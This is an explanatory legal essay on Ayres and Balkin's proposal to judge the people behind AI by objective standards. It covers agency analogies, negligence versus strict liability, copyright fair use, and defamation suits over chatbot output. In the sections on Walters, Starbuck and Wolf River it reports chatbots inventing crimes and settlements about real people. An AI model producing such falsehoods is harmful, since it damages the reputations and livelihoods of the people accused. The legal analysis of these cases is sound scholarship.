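# Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin on AI law as the law of risky agents without intentions

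## The proposal: objective standards for the people behind AI

Liability law for artificial intelligence determines who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. Much of it comes from older rules written for people, and many of those rules require mens rea, a state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. An AI program, whether a chatbot or a system that acts by itself, can do the same damage as a person without anyone having known about it or wanted it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale Law School professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts and legislatures should stop looking for a state of mind and instead measure the conduct of the people behind the program against an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done.

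Ayres is a lawyer and economist who teaches contracts as well as law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives they create. Balkin is a constitutional lawyer who works on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The core argument in their draft, dated 1 June 2024, is worded almost identically to that in the final version, which the University of Chicago Law Review Online published on 27 November 2024. They also wrote a short summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog.

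The idea behind the proposal is older than the essay. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, a lecture that became a law review article in 2017, Balkin (2016) warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the machine. He argued that laws of robotics should bind the humans and organisations that use robots. The 2024 draft quotes the article's line that "the problem isn't the robots; it's the humans". On this view, a complaint about an algorithm is a complaint about whoever chose to use it. Balkin also compared the harm that algorithms do to pollution, which shifts the costs of an activity onto other people, and the essay uses that comparison in its claim about who should bear the costs of AI.

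Ayres and Balkin start from the problem that replacing a person with an AI program can remove liability that depends on someone's knowledge. Suppose a lender is liable only if it knowingly reports a false debt. If a clerk reports a debt he knows is false, the victim can sue. If the lender replaces the clerk with an AI program that sends the same report, and nobody at the lender knows the debt is false, the victim can no longer sue, even though the harm is the same and the lender is no more careful. *The Algorithm Made Me Do It and Other Bad Excuses* (2017) had already argued that a defendant should not escape liability merely because an algorithm caused the harm. Ayres and Balkin add a method for closing the gap across many fields of law at once.

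Ayres and Balkin base their method on the premise that AI programs, "at least the ones we currently have", lack the kind of intentions humans have. However, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

### Two ways to do without a state of mind

Courts have long had to decide cases without knowing what someone was thinking, and a corporation or partnership may have no single mind to examine. Ayres and Balkin take two techniques from that experience.

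One approach is to ascribe an intention, which means the law treats an actor as having meant something, whatever the actor actually meant. Their example is intentional torts, which are civil wrongs, such as battery, that normally require intent. A man who throws a stone into a packed crowd may sincerely hope to miss everyone, but if he knows the stone is substantially certain to hit someone, the law treats him as if he meant it to.

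The other technique is to judge people's conduct against a standard, regardless of what they thought or intended. Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is a familiar example. A driver who thought she was driving safely is still liable if a reasonable driver would have slowed down. Contract law works in a similar way. If a buyer accepts a letter that plainly offers two pianos, the seller must sell both, even if he privately meant to keep one. The standard can also be higher than reasonableness. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first and owes that person the highest standard of care.

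Ayres and Balkin would use both techniques for AI. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would judge the people who design, maintain and deploy it by an objective standard.

The presumption goes further than the tort rule Ayres and Balkin cite for it. That rule, in a comment to section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, covers an actor who *knows* that the harm is certain or nearly so. It therefore depends on the actor's state of mind, whereas the presumption covers foreseeable harm, a much broader category. A company can foresee that its chatbot will say false things about some people without anyone knowing that it will make a particular false statement about a particular person. In their Oxford summary, Ayres and Balkin tie the presumption to the actor's knowledge, which brings it closer to the tort rule but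 raises the awkward question of what a program knows. The difference may matter little in practice, because a court that asks which consequences of a program were foreseeable will end up asking what its designers ought to have foreseen, which is close to a negligence test.

Ayres and Balkin's main rule is that where the law requires mens rea of a human actor, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, it should require only unreasonable conduct by the people responsible for an AI program. Rules that are already stricter on defendants would stay the same. These include negligence, a fiduciary's duty of the highest care, and strict liability, which makes defendants pay for harm however careful they were. The proposal can therefore make liability for AI easier to establish than liability for the same act by a human, but never harder. Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective standards, which depend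 on what someone actually knew or intended, exist to protect human liberty, above all the liberty to speak, and that a program has no liberty to protect.

That justification is weaker than it first appears, because the program is never the defendant. A person or a company pays the damages, and a person would go to prison. Ayres and Balkin name criminal law among the fields where the problem arises, but they don't work through a criminal example. It would be a drastic change if a crime that requires purpose could be committed by maintaining software poorly. The proposal looks much easier to defend for civil claims against companies.

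### Three routes to a responsible human

An objective standard has to apply to someone. Ayres and Balkin insist that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", and they describe three ways the law can reach them.

A person may be legally responsible for what the program does on their behalf. This responsibility is modeled on agency law, which governs agents who act for a principal. For example, a purchasing manager who signs an order commits the company to pay. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is also liable for torts that employees commit while acting within the scope of their employment, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. This holds even if the employer hired and trained them impeccably. Legislatures have already extended something like the contract rule to software. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under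 which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A firm whose AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases) orders ten thousand chairs could not object that nobody knew about the order.

People may also be liable for their own carelessness. An employer who fails to train or supervise staff properly is at fault, and Ayres and Balkin would say the same of a business that deploys a badly trained or poorly controlled AI program. They extend the point to the people who design, program and train it, and think the best comparison for these cases is a defectively designed product. Courts decide product design cases with a risk-utility test, which weighs the risk a safer design would remove against the cost of that design. A chatbot without a filter for invented crimes might fail the test if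 an effective filter was cheap, and pass if the only available filter was expensive and caught almost nothing.

Finally, someone who hosts a program for other people to use typically knows nothing about any particular conversation. But if a reasonable person would know that the program may harm its users or third parties, the host has a duty to make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances.

This last duty depends largely on what counts as foreseeable. A developer can nearly always say that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events that led to an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law and autonomous AI agents, argues that this defence misplaces responsibility when it rests on how novel or obscure the causal path was. Ayres and Balkin do not address the question, but a duty that arises when a program "may cause harm" seems to require foresight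 of the kind of harm, not of every step towards it.

The routes can overlap. A company that trains a chatbot, offers it to the public and also uses it to answer its own customers could face a claim through each of them. Ayres and Balkin want nobody, on any route, to owe less care because an AI agent has replaced a human one. A firm that lets software manage its clients' savings, for example, would owe them what a human fiduciary would.

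### How far the comparison with agency goes

A court can judge a company's own conduct, such as careless training, defective design or unsafe hosting, without agency law. To hold someone responsible for the program's acts, the proposal uses agency law to link the program to a principal. This link is the part of the proposal with the least support in existing doctrine. The objective standards come from several fields, mainly tort, contract and fiduciary law.

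The leading statement of US agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person, the principal, shows assent that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A program gives no such consent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the comment to section 1.04, under which a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. Legal scholars remain divided, though Kolt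 reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense.

Ayres and Balkin do not address this comment. They say that a reasonable person's judgment determines whether an agency relationship exists, but the provision they cite, section 2.02(3), is about how an agent may reasonably understand the principal's objectives. That provision bears on the extent of an agent's authority, and it applies only once someone is already an agent.

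None of this defeats the essay, because Ayres and Balkin offer agency as a comparison. They write that "we might think of" AI programs as acting for human beings, and that the programs are "like" agents. But the comparison doesn't give a plaintiff a legal claim. Respondeat superior requires an employee who committed a tort, and a court would have to extend the doctrine before a chatbot could count as that employee.

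Victims might not want agency law extended to AI. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who observes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law therefore stops helping victims in the most worrying cases, when an AI system does something its user never directed. A company could argue that its AI agent had acted on its own. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its principal drafter), rules out that argument by rejecting the comparison between programs and agents. DeMott explains that a program is not a person that can hold rights and owe duties, and so belongs with typewriters and fax machines. An employer may escape liability when an employee leaves the job to go on a "frolic" of his own, but a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, even if neither its designer nor its user foresaw the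 malfunction.

Calling the program a tool thus fits Ayres and Balkin's emphasis on the people behind it better than calling it an agent. The drawback for them is that the owner of a faulty fax machine does not automatically pay for the harm the fault causes, so the victim may again have to prove carelessness.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to AI agents. They instead treat it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to limit an agent's authority, and look for solutions in software, such as the interfaces that determine which services an AI agent can reach. They summarise Ayres and Balkin as wanting the law to treat AI agents as "unmanaged, risky agents", which leaves out the half of Ayres and Balkin's essay about who pays. Kolt's argument is closer to that half. He doubts that the incentives,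 monitoring and penalties principals ordinarily use to control human agents will work on software that is opaque and very fast. If he is right, penalties have to fall on people to have any effect.

The purpose of agency law is also worth keeping even where its definitions do not fit. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains the whole field as "cost-benefit internalization", meaning that the law lets principals act through agents but does not let them escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. Ayres and Balkin want the same for AI. Companies, they write, must "internalize the costs of the risks they impose on society". Whether their proposal would achieve this depends on which objective standard a court applies, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters.

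### Who pays for the harm that remains

A company runs a chatbot that makes 500 false accusations a year. Each does $10,000 of harm, for a total of $5 million. Filter A would cost $1 million a year and prevent 300 of the accusations. Filter B, added to A, would cost another $2 million and prevent 100 more.

Filter A is worth installing because it prevents $3 million of harm for $1 million. Filter B is not worth installing on these figures, because it costs $20,000 to stop each accusation that would have done $10,000 of harm. A court applying negligence or the risk-utility test would expect the company to install A and would not blame it for leaving out B.

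| Filters in use | Accusations left | Harm to victims | Cost of filters | Total cost | Company bears under negligence | Company bears under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $3 million or more | $5 million |
| A | 200 | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| A and B | 100 | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | $3 million | $4 million |

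(Without any filter, a negligent company owes at least the $3 million of harm that A would have prevented. It may owe more if nobody can tell which accusations those were.)

Installing A is the company's cheapest option under either rule, so in this example strict liability does not lead it to install any more filters. But strict liability makes the company pay for the $2 million of harm that A does not prevent, which negligence would leave with the 200 people whom the chatbot falsely accused.

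Read literally, then, the demand that AI companies internalize the costs of their risks requires strict liability. Under negligence, the company pays only for reasonable precautions, and strangers bear the remaining losses. Ayres and Balkin accept negligence, strict liability or the fiduciary's highest standard of care in principle. But they write far more often of reasonable care and reasonable reduction of risk. A company that installs A has reduced its risk reasonably, so under negligence it owes its victims nothing.

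The difference also affects whether the company runs the chatbot at all. Suppose the chatbot brings in $2.5 million a year before any of these costs. Under negligence, the company spends $1 million on filter A and keeps $1.5 million. Under strict liability, it loses $500,000 and has to improve the chatbot, charge more for it or close it. Ayres and Balkin say that regulation must reach companies' "choices to use AI in the first place". Negligence affects that choice only weakly, since a lawsuit about filters seldom becomes one about whether the product should exist. But strict liability could lead the company to close a chatbot that gives users several million dollars' worth of help they do not pay for, which could leave people worse off overall.

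Strict liability and negligence also differ in two practical ways. Under strict liability, the company would gain from any new filter that removed the remaining harm for less than $2 million, even if no court would ever have heard of it. Under negligence, the company has little reason to look for such a filter. A negligence court also needs to know what filters A and B cost and how well they work, which the company knows and the victim does not.

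The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Ayres and Balkin cite in a footnote, tries to combine the two rules. Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced it in December 2023. For violations of securities law, it would replace the required state of mind with strict liability, unless the defendant took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. That exception probably removes most of the difference between the two rules. If the same formula applied to the chatbot, a company with filter A would have a good defence, and the victims would bear the $2 million loss.

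It is also unclear whether negligence satisfies Ayres and Balkin's own principle about replacing people with software. Suppose the company used to employ researchers to answer the same questions, and they carelessly made 200 false accusations a year. Under respondeat superior, the company would have owed $2 million, however well it had trained them. It then replaces them with the chatbot with filter A, which also makes 200 false accusations a year. If a court examines only the design, the company owes nothing, so it has avoided $2 million of liability by replacing people with a program. To prevent that, the court would have to judge each answer as if a person had given it, and hold the company liable whenever a person would have been careless. Ayres and Balkin do not choose between these approaches in general, but for a chatbot that invents a crime, they choose the comparison with a defective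 product.

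## A chatbot that invents a crime: defamation and Walters v. OpenAI

Ayres and Balkin cite *Walters v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that was still pending when they wrote. A radio host sued the maker of ChatGPT over a hallucination, meaning a falsehood that a language model makes up.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, was researching a suit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT responded that it could not open links, but he kept trying and eventually got a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. It named the treasurer as Mark Walters,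 a nationally syndicated radio host whom the real complaint did not mention. On Walters's account, as reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, ChatGPT then generated an entire fake complaint with the wrong case number. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

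### Why the law protects careless speakers

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must show that the speaker was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who is suing. A private person can usually win by proving negligence. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The actual malice rule goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court overturned an Alabama jury's $500,000 award to a city commissioner over factual errors in an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. If newspapers had to pay for every careless mistake about an official, they would also drop true stories.

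Justice Elena Kagan gave similar reasons in her opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a prosecution for online threats, and Ayres and Balkin quote that opinion at length. People may not know exactly which speech is illegal, or they may fear that a court will get it wrong or that they can't afford to defend themselves in court, so they keep quiet about things they have every right to say. Requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces that fear, but it also lets some harmful speech go unpunished.

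Ayres and Balkin think that tradeoff is not justified for AI, because a program has no liberty to lose and doesn't worry about legal fees.

A chatbot's users have First Amendment interests of their own, because the amendment also protects people's right to receive information. Ayres and Balkin reply that the standard of protection is generally the same whether a court starts from the speaker or the listener. For example, a speaker who defames a senator with actual malice is liable even if the audience wanted to hear the statement. But this example shows only that listeners' rights cannot give a speaker more protection than the actual malice rule does, whereas Ayres and Balkin want to give chatbot speech less. If the standard is the same for speakers and listeners, people who ask a chatbot about a senator also have a claim to the actual malice rule. Ayres and Balkin can still argue that a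 program has no state of mind to examine, but a court could instead examine the state of mind of the people who run it.

The companies that pay the damages can also fear lawsuits. The defendant in *Sullivan* was a corporation. A company that must pay for careless errors might have its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians' criminal records, including those it would have answered correctly. It may withhold accurate statements more readily than a newspaper would, because a newspaper that has spent months on an investigation has a reason to defend it, while an AI company has no stake in any single answer.

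Ayres and Balkin don't address this objection directly. They say that the law should not chill useful innovation and that negligence is flexible enough to avoid doing so. They have a point, because a company that has taken reasonable care isn't liable and need not refuse everything. But in *Sullivan* the Supreme Court found that a negligence standard gave speech too little protection. The *Times* had failed to check the advertisement against its own files, which the Court considered negligent at most, and not enough for liability. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the people who placed that advertisement had something to say, whereas nobody meant to say what a chatbot hallucinates. That difference is real, but it doesn't help users who lose accurate answers. The objection matters much less for private plaintiffs, since negligence is already the usual rule in their cases.

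### The model as a defective product

In a negligence case, Ayres and Balkin would compare a language model to a defective product and ask whether its designers were negligent in designing and training it. They would not compare it to a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to research a topic and check their sources before they publish, while a language model predicts text in response to a prompt.

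Under this approach, designers must take reasonable care in choosing training material, include algorithms that detect and block harmful output, test thoroughly, and keep updating the system as new problems appear. They must also warn users when a model is unusually likely to produce falsehoods, or when its falsehoods would be unusually damaging. A warning doesn't excuse a careless design, just as a label on a saw doesn't excuse leaving off a cheap guard. Designers are also responsible for foreseeable misuse, because any reasonable designer knows that some people will use a chatbot to smear others.

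Several companies often share this work. One may train the underlying model, another may adapt it with further training, and a third may offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin say that each company's duty depends on its role, as it does among firms that jointly make a finished product, but they don't say which company owes which duty. Some duties seem easy to assign, since only the first company chooses the original training data and the last is most likely to hear from people the chatbot has defamed. Responsibility for filters is harder to assign, because any of the three could install one and each could say it was relying on the others.

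Users also have duties if they publish what a chatbot gives them. If the user is another AI program, Ayres and Balkin would again apply the product approach. Human users have intentions, so ordinary defamation law would apply to them, with two changes. Someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would count as having actual malice. And users would have to take reasonable steps to verify what they publish, at least until models become reliable enough. The second change fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. A blogger who carelessly repeats a chatbot's claim about a senator is a human being with a liberty to protect, so by Ayres and Balkin's own reasoning she should be liable only if she acted with actual malice.

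Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over its ideas or expression. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that the classification matters because calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of liability law.

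The Florida judge's distinction helps a defamation plaintiff less than it helped the boy's mother. A missing age check is a defect in an app regardless of the chatbot's output, but a false accusation harms someone only through its meaning. Product liability also deals mainly with injuries to people and property, not to reputations. That may be why Ayres and Balkin call the product an "analogy" and base the duty on negligence.

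### The ruling for OpenAI

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself.

Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could not open the link and that its information stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms also warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

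Cason also found no fault. Georgia law compares the defendant with a reasonable publisher of ordinary skill in its profession, and Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done or how OpenAI fell short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason answered that a developer would then be liable for every mistake its language model made, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which would be strict liability. She also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

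The remaining ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

Ayres and Balkin reject the publisher standard as a comparison, yet the evidence Cason weighed was about design. She found that OpenAI had "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Ayres and Balkin's test would probably have produced the same result on this record. Under an objective standard, the victim does not have to prove what someone knew, but must still prove what a careful company would have done. That takes expert witnesses and access to the company's engineering records, which would cost most people more than they could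 hope to win.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out another problem with the ruling. Cason gave weight to industry practice, but OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the practice by which a court then judges it. Negligence law doesn't have to defer to industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The risk-utility test also considers more than custom. According to Law360, a legal clinic at New York University that supported neither side had suggested a similar approach, urging the court to ask which design decision would have prevented the false output. Walters had no answer to that question either.

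In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adapting product liability's malfunction doctrine to negligence claims involving foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. Under that doctrine, the owner of a new car whose brakes fail can win without identifying the faulty part. With a similar rule, Walters might not have had to find the flaw in ChatGPT. But every language model hallucinates sometimes, and if each hallucination counts as a malfunction, the rule comes close to the strict liability that Cason refused to impose.

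The ruling on warnings threatens Ayres and Balkin's scheme more than the ruling on care does. They say that a warning cannot excuse bad design, but if a warning means that no reasonable reader believes the output, the case ends before the court considers design. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough, there is little point in suing over hallucinations. But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, and Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, suggests that this defense may weaken as people rely more on AI.

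### The suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that sued Google in March 2025, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company says that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches returned a claim that it had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River. The customers evidently believed the claim and acted on it. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it needs to prove only negligence, which would make its case a much better test of the design standard than *Walters*.

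Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has more evidence about what the company knew. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements from its chatbots, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had shot a man in the leg, and that he had joined the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson said that most of the allegations related to hallucinations by Bard, an older model, and that Google had addressed those hallucinations in 2023. But Starbuck dates all 22 statements to August through October 2025, after he had complained publicly and written twice to Google's legal department.

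Google relied on *Walters* in asking the court to dismiss the suit, but Judge Meghan Adams refused in July 2026. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) points out that Cason ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown which disclaimers Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require that a reader believed the statement. A complaint in Delaware survives a motion to dismiss if success is merely possible, so the decision is little indication of who will win. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams did not decide that point.

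Adams's treatment of actual malice is more relevant to Ayres and Balkin's argument. They write that it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice, and Adams does not ask that. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Adams thought it possible that Starbuck's letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached those people, who then did nothing.

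On this reading, the subjective test still works once a victim has complained, because someone at the company may then know about the false statement. The gap that worries Ayres and Balkin is mostly in the period before anyone complains. Some of it remains afterwards, because an employee who learns that a chatbot has invented an assault doesn't know that it will invent a shooting next month. A court would have to decide whether knowing that the chatbot keeps making up crimes about the same man is enough. Under a negligence standard, the court could avoid that question and consider what a reasonable company would have done after receiving the letters.

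Starbuck also relies on a chatbot's statement that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. This statement seems no more reliable than the chatbot's output about the shooting.

Another plaintiff has pleaded a theory very close to Ayres and Balkin's. In April, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published extracts from her complaint against OpenAI. She says that a man used ChatGPT to write clinical-sounding reports defaming her and sent them to her family and colleagues, and that OpenAI did nothing when she reported him by name. She claims negligence and defective design, arguing that OpenAI had removed safeguards that made the model reject false premises and that this misuse was foreseeable.

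In June 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two companies in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, an argument that had succeeded in Georgia. According to Connor, reporting for Deutsche Welle, the judges said the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. The decision rests on German law, but its reasoning about readers could also apply to Wolf River's case.

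### Section 230

Ayres and Balkin do not discuss Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that *someone else* provided. Under it, a person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue the author but not Facebook. If the law covered chatbots, it could block many of the claims Ayres and Balkin want to allow.

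The two main US rulings on AI defamation do not settle whether Section 230 immunity applies, because neither Cason's grounds nor Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit involved it. The closest ruling, *Bouck*, concerns advertising. The court let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content, which would take it outside the immunity. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came before any findings of fact and does not bind other courts.

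The wording of the statute favours Walters and Starbuck, since nobody else provided the accusations against them. The case is harder when an AI program accurately repeats a defamatory claim from somebody's website. The information then comes from someone else, so the company might be immune even if it designed its program carelessly.

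## Training on copyrighted works: fair use in return for reducing risk

Ayres and Balkin also apply their approach to copyright. A company that trains a language model copies enormous numbers of books and articles, often without the owners' permission, and the finished model sometimes reproduces parts of them. Owners can sue over both kinds of copying. AI companies usually answer that the copying is fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence.

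### Where intention matters

Copyright infringement requires no intent. Someone who copies a protected photograph, honestly believing it is free to use, has still infringed. Ayres and Balkin point out that state of mind matters only for the size of the damages and for liability for other people's infringement.

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act generally sets them between $750 and $30,000 per work, and raises the maximum to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 1,000 infringed works, a court could award at most $30 million, or $150 million if the infringement was willful.

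The music industry's suit against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers shared songs illegally, shows how much a finding of willfulness can raise damages. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the suit covered 10,017 works, and a jury found willful infringement and awarded $1 billion. Without willfulness, the maximum award would have been about $300 million.

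Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model cannot infringe willfully, because it has no intentions. This makes willfulness hard to establish when a chatbot recites a page of a novel and nobody at the company knew it would. It is much less of a problem for training, because people choose what to copy, and a court can examine what they knew without considering the model's intentions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, downloaded at least five million books from a library he knew to be pirated.

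Ayres and Balkin say that copyright liability should depend on whether particular people acted reasonably, but they do not say whether their main rule should also apply to damages. If it did, a company with an unreasonably weak filter could face the $150,000 ceiling even if nobody there knew of the copying or was reckless about it. That seems harsh for a penalty aimed at deliberate wrongdoing.

The Supreme Court has moved in the opposite direction on liability for other people's infringement. In March 2026 it held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox, the provider Sony had sued, had received 163,148 notices about infringing accounts in roughly two years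 and, by Sony's count, had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. The Court held that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough to make a provider liable.

Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the provider had taken reasonable steps. After *Cox*, lower courts cannot adopt that test for contributory infringement, so Congress would have to. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law too far. She relied on the same Restatement comment that Ayres and Balkin cite for ascribed intention, but she read it as requiring fairly specific knowledge. Even her opinion therefore does not support their broader presumption about foreseeable consequences.

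The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, notes that *Cox* may also affect generative AI services. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write out the lyrics of a hit song and posts them online. If the user is the infringer and the company merely supplied a tool, *Cox* protects the company. If the company's own system made the copy, the company may have infringed directly, whatever its intent. The copyright owner could also argue that the company profited directly from infringement it had the right and ability to supervise. *Cox* did not decide that separate ground of liability, which may fit a company that can filter every answer more closely than it fits an internet provider.

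### Endless outputs and countless owners

To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character. Ayres and Balkin object that the doctrine was designed for comparing one new work with one original, such as a parody with the song it mocks. A program that recombines millions of works can generate an unlimited number of new ones, and no court could compare each of them with the originals.

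This is a good argument against judging a chatbot one answer at a time, but the first judges to rule on training large language models did not judge them that way. They asked whether the training itself was a fair use, which let them decide without comparing every output with every book.

Licensing would avoid the fair use question, and some AI companies already buy licences. Ayres and Balkin suggest that companies could make this easier by forming a collective organisation modelled on ASCAP and BMI, which license public performances of music for many songwriters and publishers. They doubt this would be enough. Music licensing works partly because ownership is relatively concentrated, whereas training data includes the work of countless individuals, some abroad or impossible to trace. Large copyright owners may refuse to license their works for training a machine that will compete with them.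 The biggest AI companies also hold data from their own users, which they already have permission to use and may not want to share with rivals.

The evidence from *Bartz* is mixed. Anthropic's head of book acquisition sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought that continuing them might have led to agreements, like those another technology company soon reached. The case later settled, and Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. Many owners can therefore be found when there is money for them. But the settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration, whose owners are the easiest to find, while Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, including duplicates.

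### The safe harbor

A safe harbor protects a party from liability if it has taken specified steps. Ayres and Balkin would have fair use work in this way, making it depend on steps that reduce the risk of infringement.

A company would filter the model's output, blocking answers that copy large chunks of the training material or closely resemble it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, already lets users block suggestions that match public code, and YouTube checks uploaded videos against a database of protected works. An AI company has an advantage because it had access to the works it trained on and can compare answers with them.

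The company would also filter prompts. Some chatbots let a user paste in a whole novel and ask for a sequel, so the company might check prompts for unlicensed works from its training data and disable any that contain them. It might have to keep both filters up to date and remove material when a copyright owner asks, as websites do under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

The filters need not be perfect. If a reasonable filter stops 950 of every 1,000 answers that would reproduce protected passages, the company keeps its fair use defence. As under negligence law, the copyright owners affected by the other 50 receive no compensation.

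Each step is harder than it sounds. Software can find a copied paragraph fairly easily, but even judges disagree about whether a new story is too similar to an old one. A prompt filter might stop a student from pasting in a chapter of a book she owns and asking what it means. A company cannot simply delete a novel from a trained model the way a website deletes a file, because what the model learned from it is spread across billions of numbers. The company could block matching answers or, at far greater cost, retrain the model without the book. An output filter may also require the company to keep copies of the works for comparison. Alsup did not decide whether keeping those copies is lawful, because neither side had raised the question.

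It is also unclear how much protection the safe harbor gives. Ayres and Balkin first call the steps "a condition of a fair use defense", which suggests that a company must take them and may still lose on other grounds. They then write that if a company has made sufficient efforts, "its practices constitute fair use", which would end the case. This second version would give AI companies a defence that no human copier has, since a person who copies a book cannot escape liability by showing that she tried hard not to. That would depart from their general approach, under which AI never gets an easier rule than people do.

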